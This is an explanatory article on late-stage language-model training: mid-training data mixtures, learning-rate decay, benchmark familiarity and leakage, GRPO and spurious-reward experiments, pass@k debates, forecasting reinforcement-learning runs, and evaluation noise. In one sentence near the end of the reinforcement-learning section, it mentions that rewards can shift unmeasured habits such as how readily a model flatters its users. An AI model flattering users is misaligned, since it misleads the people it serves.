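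The first microanneals combined about 200 million tokens of mathematics with web text. A run of 576 million tokens, about a seven-thousandth of the pre-training total, raised the score on 200 GSM8K questions from 28.5% to 63.5%. When the team diluted the same mathematics to roughly a tenth of the mixture, the score was 61.0%. The score was 66.0% when each mathematical text was used twice and 65.0% when each was used four times, but on a test this short, a difference of a few points can easily be due to chance.

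Another comparison used TinyGSM, a set of 11 million synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, with answers written as Python code. Training on a version that kept the code lowered the score slightly, to 25.0%. The team then had a language model rewrite the problems and solutions as prose, and training on that version raised the score to 65.5%. GSM8K solutions are written in words, so the form of the answer mattered. It may not have been the only cause, since the prose run used twice as many tokens and the prose may have included steps that the code left implicit.

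Microanneals show which data source raises a chosen benchmark score, so developers can easily end up choosing data to suit the benchmark. The OLMo 2 team limited this risk by looking at only 200 of the 1,319 test questions while making decisions. Microsoft AI also ran microanneals, but judged them by loss on held-out text.

Larger trials separated the effect of the data from that of the learning rate. Each started from the same checkpoint and used 50 billion tokens:

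| Mid-training mixture | Multiple-choice tests | MMLU | 200 GSM8K questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained checkpoint) | 69.6 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Same mixture as pre-training | 74.0 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web and reference text | 75.2 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web text and instructions | 74.2 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Better web text and mathematics | 75.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |

With the old mixture and a falling learning rate, the multiple-choice average rose by 4.4 points, most of the improvement that any mixture achieved, but the GSM8K score did not rise. A mixture with instructions raised the GSM8K score to 46.0% even though it contained no mathematics collection, which suggests that the model struggled with word problems partly because it had trouble answering questions.

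### Larger models gain fewer points

The OLMo 2 team measured four sizes of model before and after mid-training:

| Weights | GSM8K | Share of GSM8K errors removed | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.3 → 43.8 | 42% | 26.9 → 44.3 | 31.9 → 43.7 |
| 7 billion | 24.1 → 67.5 | 57% | 59.8 → 63.7 | 53.0 → 62.9 |
| 13 billion | 37.3 → 75.1 | 60% | 63.4 → 67.5 | 58.9 → 68.3 |
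| 32 billion | 56.2 → 78.8 | 52% | 72.9 → 74.9 | 66.3 → 73.3 |

The largest model gained about half as many points on GSM8K as the 7-billion-weight model, but it started with fewer errors and removed a similar share of them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models had more pre-training and their final versions averaged runs on 100 and 300 billion tokens.

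Still, a developer who measures a 40-point gain on a small model should not expect as large a gain on a large one, because pre-training will already have given the large model some of what the late data supplies. Comparing base models at different stages is also risky. The 7-billion-weight model after mid-training scored 11 points higher on GSM8K than the 32-billion-weight model before mid-training, but 11 points lower than the larger model after mid-training.

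### Knowledge or familiarity with the test?

On MMLU, the smallest model went from barely above the 25% expected from guessing to 44.3%. It is unlikely to have learned that much about 57 subjects from 50 billion tokens. It may have already held many of the facts without being able to use them in a multiple-choice exam.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found gaps of this kind by tracking a set of facts through training. The model could use the facts to complete sentences after 70,000 steps, to answer open questions after 85,000, and to answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It could not reliably judge whether a statement of a fact was true until a late stage of training on long texts.

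In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much this familiarity affects test scores. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding instruction data or choosing a data mixture by its benchmark results. They do not consider this cheating, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

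They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to report such practices. At equal pre-training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K, and both gaps shrank to half a point. They also recreated the gaps using only older models. Those fine-tuned on this data beat the unchanged originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K.

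Task training also reduced the amount of pre-training at which abilities seemed to emerge. Older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pre-training before their MMLU scores rose above chance, and switching to the Brier score did not remove this jump. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they needed about a twentieth as much pre-training. Some thresholds in earlier studies may therefore mark the point at which a model learns the multiple-choice format without fine-tuning.

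The result for GSM8K is more ambiguous. A model trained on six hundred thousand worked problems learns some mathematics as well as a format, and that much practice could erase a real head start. The experiment shows that developers can reproduce the newer models' advantage with relatively little training. The advantage may still be worth having, since a user would rather have a model that solves word problems without further training.

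Wang and Heckel (2026) used much less instruction in a later experiment, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They first applied reinforcement learning to each model with a single solved example. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. In published scores, several specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math, an open model with 7 billion weights, averaged 27 points above the base model. The gap nearly vanished after every model had been trained this way, though models fine-tuned on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead.

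Wang and Heckel also found that the earlier method is sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data, which changed accuracy on one mathematics benchmark by over 16%. With their own method, accuracy varied by less than 1% depending on which single example they used. Because their method trains on the test questions, they checked for memorisation by training on half of a benchmark and testing on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost equal, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation, but the models could still have learned some mathematics from the training.

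### Have the test questions leaked?

If newer models had simply memorised leaked questions, they should do better however the tester asks them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this with ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Testers usually score these in "cloze" form, in which the model sees no list of options and the tester compares the probability the model gives each answer as a continuation. In this form, the newer models led by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and neither lead was significant. When the researchers listed the options as in MMLU, the leads grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Changing MMLU to cloze form cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

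That is good evidence against leakage as the main cause of the score changes on multiple-choice tests. It leaves open whether leakage is the main cause on GSM8K, where models write out their answers.

The OLMo 2 team disclosed that its mixtures contained material very similar to the test questions. This material included GSM8K's official training questions and 7,924 synthetic examples made by changing the numbers in them. A tiny amount of such material is not enough by itself to raise scores much. In two of the mixtures without instructions or extra mathematics, the official training questions made up 0.003% of the text, and the resulting models scored 28.5% and 30.5%, about the same as the checkpoint they started from. The big gains came when the team added far more text of a similar kind.

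A data mixture can also become more similar to a test without containing near-copies of its questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Even the highest-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest question, where 1 is a perfect match.

Tests that the OLMo 2 team set aside during development suggest how far the improvement spreads. Between pre-training and the end of mid-training, the 7-billion-weight model gained 5.8 points on AGIEval (a collection of human exams), 3.6 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 3.4 on a trivia test. It gained 43.4 points on GSM8K. The model improved in general, but the gain was many times larger on the skill the team had chosen the data to improve.

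### The best data meets the smallest steps

At a constant learning rate, late examples count for more because less training follows to overwrite them. When the rate is falling, the last examples also move the weights least, which works against this effect.

The one-dimensional valley used earlier to explain the drop in loss shows the trade-off. A batch moves the model in proportion to the learning rate, and each later step removes part of that movement:

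influence of a batch = rate at its step × (1 − *h* · rate at the next step) × … × (1 − *h* · rate at the last step)

If the curvature *h* is 0.1 and the learning rate stays at 0.4, the final batch has an influence of 0.40 and a batch 50 steps earlier has 0.05. Suppose instead that the rate falls in a straight line from 0.4 to zero over the last 100 steps. A batch at the start of the decay then has an influence of 0.05, one halfway through has 0.12, and one ten steps from the end has 0.04. In this example, the best place for valuable data is the middle of the decay.

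Real models show something similar. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's loss on each part of its training data, in the order of training. When the learning rate falls in abrupt steps, this loss can be lowest on data from well before the end, so recency isn't all that matters. In trials that put the same high-quality data into different tenths of training, the model did best when the data went where this loss was lowest.

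In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted 30 billion tokens of web text from worst to best by an automatic quality score. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on either the sorted text or the same text shuffled. At a constant learning rate, the sorted text gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality held-out text. A warmup-stable-decay schedule removed most of this advantage, and a cosine schedule removed even more. The test somewhat favours the sorted order, because the model sees the training text most similar to the test text last.

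They tried two remedies. The first lowered the learning rate only to about a third of its peak, and the second kept it constant and averaged the last six checkpoints, which removes noise without shrinking the steps. With sorted data, averaging gave a mean benchmark score of 50.95, compared with 50.56 for shuffled data with ordinary decay. In a mid-training experiment, where good data was scarcer, the improvement was 1.2 points, and combining both remedies raised it to about 1.7. These gains are modest, were measured at a single small scale, and are far smaller than the effect of adding the right mathematics data to OLMo 2.

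Other results seem to point the other way. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, found that lowering the learning rate in a straight line to zero consistently beat other schedules. In one case, a model with 610 million weights reached a lower loss this way than it did when trained on 2.5 times as much data with a rate that fell to a tenth of its peak. Luo and colleagues also found that a final rate near zero worked best when the text was shuffled. The disagreement is about runs that save their best data for the end.

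*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) largely answers this question with more than 250 training runs. In the main experiment, a model with 630 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. The researchers varied when the model saw the mathematical text and when the learning rate fell, and measured the final loss on mathematics.

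Starting the mathematics early and mixing it with web text worked better if the rate fell throughout this second period, but if the rate stayed constant, it was better to save the mathematics for the end and use it undiluted. The same change to the data could therefore help or hurt, depending on the schedule. The best results came from bringing in the mathematics while the rate was still high and lowering the rate only towards the end. When the team switched to a fixed mixture, the best decay covered the last 40% of training on that mixture. Across all 19 sets of comparisons, which included mixture-of-experts models, the best decay covered the last 10% to 40%.

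This fits the valley picture, since the model needs large steps to learn from the new data and small ones afterwards to reduce the noise. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) is also consistent with this. It found that better data over the last 10% of training helped with a warmup-stable-decay schedule but slightly lowered the score with a cosine schedule. The cosine schedule's learning rate is already low by then, and the Index team suspects this kept the model from adapting enough. But all these models are small, and the results from the 250 runs are for loss, which may not translate into benchmark scores.

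### What shows up only after post-training

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights and found that those with a constant learning rate consistently did better after fine-tuning than those with a decaying one. This fits Microsoft AI's preference for a gentler decay. Microsoft AI also chose its mid-training mixture to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

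*OctoThinker: Mid-training Incentivizes Reinforcement Learning Scaling* (2025) tested whether more mid-training could make Meta's Llama models better suited to reinforcement learning, and found that it could. The project first trained the models at a stable learning rate to improve their mathematical reasoning steadily. It then split the run into branches and lowered the learning rate on each while changing the data, to produce models with different behaviour.

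OctoThinker argues that learning-rate decay amplifies the effect of data added during the decay. This seems to conflict with the finding that small steps waste good data, though both could be true of a short decay that starts from a high rate. The branches make comparisons fairer because they share the same weights up to the split, so if they respond differently to the same reinforcement learning, the cause lies in the short final stage. It would still be unclear whether a better branch had learned to reason or had become more familiar with the kind of task that earns the reward.

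Few developers have enough compute to run reinforcement learning for every candidate data mixture. The Olmo 3 team used a test that needs less compute, applying supervised fine-tuning to models trained on candidate mixtures before judging the mixtures.

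## Why are the results of reinforcement learning hard to foresee?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt, raises the probability of answers that a model already gives at least occasionally. The outcome therefore depends on the base model's rare successes and existing tendencies, which are barely reflected in its loss and benchmark scores. Once a run is going well, though, its score often follows a smooth curve, and developers can sometimes forecast the second half of the run from the first.

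### One update with eight attempts

The model starts by writing, say, eight answers to the same mathematics problem. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training software then subtracts the group's mean reward:

advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

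If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. A gradient step makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage. This is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Microsoft AI and most of the researchers below used or adapted. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58.

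Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model reaches the right result despite a muddled step, the update makes the muddled step more likely too.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a model that solves the problem with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − *p*^8 − (1 − *p*)^8

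| Chance of solving the problem | Chance of a mixed group | Chance of no mixed group in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 92% |
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 10% | 57% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 8% | 45% |

A model that starts with a 10% success rate is almost certain to get a learning signal within ten groups, while one that starts at 1% may well get none. Each success makes the next more likely, so an early lead can grow. A benchmark made up mostly of easier questions would hardly distinguish the two models. Differences in starting success rate may partly explain why OctoThinker's extra mid-training made Llama models respond better to reinforcement learning.

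A model can do better in real training than in the table, because practice on one problem can help with another. Larger groups also help. With 128 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one success. Microsoft AI used groups of 128 but skipped problems this hard, reasoning that a model learns little from a group in which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. It first sampled 16 attempts and continued only if 5% to 80% were correct, then kept the full group only if 10% to 80% were correct. As a result, the hardest problems enter training only after the model has improved on others.

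### Random rewards that worked

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct reward with much worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for 300 steps. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
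| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the team chose questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded the model for repeating that answer. The random reward was a coin flip, so it contained no information about mathematics.

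The same rewards nearly always failed on other model families. Meta's Llama models and OLMo 2 stayed about level or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards, and OLMo 2 improved significantly only when the team rewarded correct answers. Two published methods that use very little feedback also worked on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others. One rewards agreement with the majority of the model's own answers, and the other trains on a single example.

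Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code when solving math problems. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with random rewards, about 96% of answers contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

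The team also got much of the gain without training. When they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the model's score rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of one of the Llama models by 21.6 points. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate with code than without it, and most of its improvement came from questions on which it stopped using code. Someone who knew only the reward and the base model's loss could not have predicted these opposite changes.

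Code explains only part of the gain. When the team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved as much on MATH-500, though less on harder tests. The team suggests that training also suppressed other unwanted behaviors, such as repetition.

### How can a coin flip have a direction?

Even when rewards are random, GRPO tends to raise the probability of common tokens because of clipping, a rule that limits how far a round of updates can change a token's probability. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes on each token should cancel on average, because random rewards give advantages that average zero. If the limit is 20% either way, it can block both upward and downward pushes on a token with a probability of 0.01. But a token with a probability of 0.90 cannot rise by 20%, since no probability exceeds 1, so the limit blocks only downward pushes,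 once the probability has fallen below 0.72.

Random rewards with clipping thus strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis in the first version of *Spurious Rewards* and tested it by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. None of those runs reproduced the improvement within 650 steps, but with other seeds, scores in runs without clipping sometimes rose or fell by chance. The later conference version presents clipping bias as the explanation.

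Another explanation is that the test questions had leaked into Qwen's training text, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues. Making the model more confident could then bring out memorised answers without improving its reasoning. Shao and colleagues' results give this some support. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which contains questions written after the models' training data ended, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so these differences are uncertain. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar questions, which simple recall would not explain.

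*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the memorisation explanation by identifying the network layers it considers responsible. But it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what is in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training datasets are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is reassuring, but the test questions could still have leaked. The paper also argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

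Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baseline used to measure these gains. They argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples or a standard instruction to reason step by step, since neither requires further training. With the Python sentence, the original model scored 64.4%. Measured from that score, the gain from random rewards is about 6 points instead of 21.

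These explanations can all be partly right. Clipping could favour a habit, and that habit could raise scores because it suits the problems or helps the model recall memorised text, or because the first measurement used a poor prompt. In each case the base model determines the result, so an experiment on one family of models is weak evidence about another.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

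If even random rewards can raise scores, perhaps correct rewards mostly bring out existing abilities too. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argue that they do. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p*,

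pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Trained models did better with few attempts, but with many attempts the base models often caught up or overtook them. A test with two invented problems shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | about 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training nearly triples the ordinary score, but the model can no longer solve one of the two problems at all. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce the reasoning found in the trained models, and that training often narrowed the range of reasoning a model could produce. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new reasoning patterns.

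*Primitives and Paths* (2026) takes up this view but warns that pass rates over many attempts are an imperfect measure of what a model can solve by reasoning. One problem is that a model can guess the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which checking the reasoning as well as the final answer changed the comparison.

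In their own experiments, the share of problems solved in many attempts sometimes rose and sometimes fell. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had reported, in which the trained model solved more problems in one attempt but fewer in 1,024. On BoxNet, a task that the Qwen model rarely solved, the share solved in one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved in 1,024 rose from 34% to 51%. On a programming test called CodeContests, adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set changed whether the share solved in many attempts rose or fell.

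Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16. For one programming question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after training used binary search. The base model may already have used binary search occasionally, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. The team's mathematical model shows that shifting probability between existing strategies could produce both the gains and the losses over many attempts.

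The effects of reinforcement learning are easier to examine in chess, because each position has few possible moves and software can check each one. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) trained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of play, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. They estimated the probability of every legal move before and after this last stage. On easy puzzles, the stage mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones, which helps explain why the success rate over 16 attempts barely improved in the larger models.

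Even the chess result fits the view that training amplifies what is already there, because a probability below 5% is not zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on problems chosen or ordered according to a plan can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. If a model's success rate rises from one in 10,000 to nine in ten, someone who makes only one attempt will reasonably call the ability new.

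Rare successes make forecasting difficult in practice. A developer would need about 30,000 attempts at one problem to have a 95% chance of seeing a success that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. An ability that looks absent before training may be too rare for any practical test to detect, but common enough to appear during a long training run. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which some problems suddenly became solvable during reinforcement learning and others never did.

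### Early choices that matter late

Decisions made during pre-training can also change how well later training works. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, after different amounts of pre-training. After instruction tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They call this "catastrophic overtraining", although the term is strong for a loss of this size.

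One explanation is that weights become more sensitive as pre-training goes on, so a change of a given size does more damage. The base model may keep improving while it becomes more fragile, and someone who tested only the base model would then choose the version that ends up worse after further training.

It is unclear how far this applies to frontier models. OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per weight, while Microsoft AI used about 860 per active weight. The effect also appeared after instruction tuning, not reinforcement learning. In a mathematics experiment by Shen and colleagues, a model with a billion weights responded better to reinforcement learning the longer it was pre-trained, up to 200 billion tokens. That is only about 200 tokens per weight, so longer pre-training may help up to a point and then hurt.

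The final learning rate is a second early choice that affects later results. Microsoft AI found that a gentler decay gave better results after reinforcement learning. A team that judged only the base model might well have chosen a steeper decay, since that usually reduces the loss. Microsoft AI reports the finding in half a sentence, without scores, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effect.

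The cause is uncertain too. Training at a higher learning rate might leave a model less easily harmed by later changes, which would fit Springer and colleagues' account of sensitivity and the better fine-tuning results of models trained without decay. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) studies the link between learning rates and overtraining. But Microsoft AI later lowered the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁶ during mid-training, so the lesson cannot simply be to avoid low rates. The only sure way to find such an effect is to run reinforcement learning from both versions and compare the results.

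### Forecasting a run from its first half

Within a single recipe, the progress of reinforcement learning can be quite regular. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, wrote that the method "remains more art than science" and set out to change that with over 400,000 hours of GPU time. They fitted each run to an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

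*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of held-out problems solved after an amount of compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a run's score starts at 0.20, has a ceiling of 0.60, and reaches its midpoint after 2,000 GPU-hours, with *B* equal to 2. The score would be 0.28 after 1,000 hours, 0.40 after 2,000, 0.52 after 4,000 and 0.58 after 8,000. Another doubling would add less than 0.02. A team that stopped at 2,000 hours would see the score still climbing fast and could easily overestimate the gain from more compute.

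Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings from their tests into a recipe called ScaleRL. In the largest run, they trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve to the first 50,000. The rest of the run followed the forecast closely. They also fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and forecast its score up to 45,000. Across three repeat runs of the recipe, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02, so a smaller difference between two recipes' ceilings is little evidence that one recipe is better.

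The curves are useful because early rankings can mislead. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling, and larger batches did the same. One of the most important settings, the numerical precision of the network's last layer, had no obvious connection with reasoning. The program that generates answers and the program that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and GRPO is very sensitive to the mismatch. Using more precise numbers in the last layer to reduce the mismatch raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In the finished recipe, removing this fix made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model but worsened Scout's results.

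These forecasts apply only under narrow conditions. The team worked almost entirely in mathematics and tested on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection. The formula applies only when the model and data are fixed. The team also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because the early scores made the fits less stable. Some settings caused runs to break down after about 4,000 hours, which a curve fitted to a healthy run would not predict. A developer still has to pay for a large part of a run before knowing how well the model will perform at the end.

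Microsoft AI describes its progress as log-linear, meaning each doubling of training steps added about the same number of points. Its model's scores on AIME 2025 and difficult programming problems kept rising over thousands of steps. But the training in science and mathematics was interrupted at times. Early on, small numerical mismatches between generation and training sometimes built up until performance collapsed. Returning to an earlier checkpoint often did not help, because the weights had become unstable long before the score fell. The team instead collected about a million of the model's own successful answers, used them to fine-tune a mid-trained model, and resumed from there. It switched to newer base models in the same way.

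A log-linear curve cannot continue forever, since no score exceeds 100%. It also looks almost the same as the middle of a sigmoid, so a developer may not be able to tell from early data which one applies. Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, but the run on mathematics and code levelled off, as a sigmoid does. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores but less so for coding and planning.

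All these methods need the start of the run they are forecasting. Shen and colleagues tried to forecast from the pre-trained model instead, using 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning in chess:

score = *f*(pre-training loss) + *g*(model size, tokens) × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*_ref)

The first term is the score at a reference amount of reinforcement-learning compute, *C*_ref. The second gives the points added by each tenfold increase in that compute. Models with lower pre-training loss tended to have higher final scores, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value, and models pre-trained on more tokens improved faster. The formula predicted each run well when fitted to the other runs. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern across 14 checkpoints.

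This is the most encouraging result so far for forecasting reinforcement learning before it starts. The formula may work so well partly because the models within each experiment had the same kind of data and recipe. Qwen, Llama and OLMo 2 differ in both, and the same rewards affected them very differently. The formula also failed on easy puzzles once the stronger models were close to a perfect score.

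A good forecast for the rewarded task also doesn't predict how training will affect the model's other behavior. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same mathematics training changed Qwen's and Gemma's performance in opposite directions on many other tasks. Rewards can also change habits that nobody measures, such as how readily a model flatters its users or how often it mentions goblins.

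## Why can developers rarely say which change made a finished model better?

Developers usually change several things at once between one model and the next, including the data, the rewards, the training settings and sometimes the size. To learn what each change contributed, they would have to retrain the model with different combinations of changes, which costs too much at full size. Test scores also vary enough by chance to hide a modest gain or make one appear where there is none. Developers have still traced some late changes to a cause, and OpenAI's goblins are the best-documented example.

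### Ten changes, 1,024 recipes

Suppose a team makes ten changes to its training recipe. It can include or leave out each one, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible recipes. Microsoft AI's main pre-training run lasted about three weeks, so trying every recipe on the same chips would take about 59 years. In practice, a team trains the full-size model once with all ten changes and compares it with the previous model. That comparison shows the total gain but not how much each change contributed.

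If each change always added the same amount, 11 runs would be enough: one with the old recipe and one for each change. But changes affect one another. Saving mathematical text for the end of training, for instance, can help or hurt depending on how the learning rate falls. A made-up case with two changes shows what this does to the credit:

| Recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| Old recipe | 70 |
| With change A | 71 |
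| With change B | 71 |
| With both | 75 |

Suppose two changes, A and B, each raise a model's score by 1 point alone but by 5 points together. Whichever change the team adds first appears to add 1 point, and the second appears to add 4. Removing either one from the finished recipe lowers the score by 4 points, so a team that tests by removal will credit the two changes with 8 points, although the whole gain is only 5.

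Game theory has a rule for dividing credit in such cases, the Shapley value. It averages a change's contribution over every order in which the team could add the changes. Here it gives A and B 2.5 points each. The shares add up to the right total, but adding or dropping either change would never move the score by 2.5 points. With ten changes, calculating the shares also requires the scores of all 1,024 recipes. Testing every change alone and in pairs would take 56 runs and would still miss any effect that depends on three changes together.

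Most teams therefore test changes separately, in ablations on small models, and combine the ones that pass. They assume that the gains carry over to full-size models and add up.

### Seven points of error on a 30-question test

Even a team with a finished model for every recipe would have to tell their scores apart. If a model has a probability *p* of answering each question correctly, and the test has *n* questions, then

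standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

On a 30-question test such as AIME, the score of a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so one model has to score roughly 20 points higher before chance is an unlikely explanation.

Finding out whether A and B help each other is harder still, because the calculation needs four scores. The interaction is the score with both changes, minus the score with A alone, minus the score with B alone, plus the score with neither: 75 − 71 − 71 + 70 = 3 points. On a 30-question test, the standard error of that result is about 15 points. To detect a 3-point interaction with reasonable confidence, the team would need a test of about 3,600 questions, or somewhat fewer if the models tend to miss the same ones.

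In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, the same mathematics tests 20 times, changing only the seed that controls how a model samples its answers. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten attempts on small tests, but many published results come from a single attempt.

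One of these models, a 1.5-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between attempts. The formula gives 8.3 points, but the measured spread is smaller because some questions are so easy or so hard for the model that it gets the same result nearly every time. Averaging ten attempts cuts the 4.8 points to about 1.5. But averaging doesn't make 30 questions a better sample of mathematics, and it leaves out the variation from training the model again with another seed.

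Testing conditions unrelated to training also changed the scores. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and changing it shifted accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored 26.6% with both.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models under uniform conditions, averaging ten attempts on each AIME test:

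| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version, 1.5 billion weights | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| The same after Open-RS1 training | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| The same after DeepScaleR training | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion weights | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| The same after LIMR training | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| The same after Oat-Zero training | 28.0 | 8.8 |

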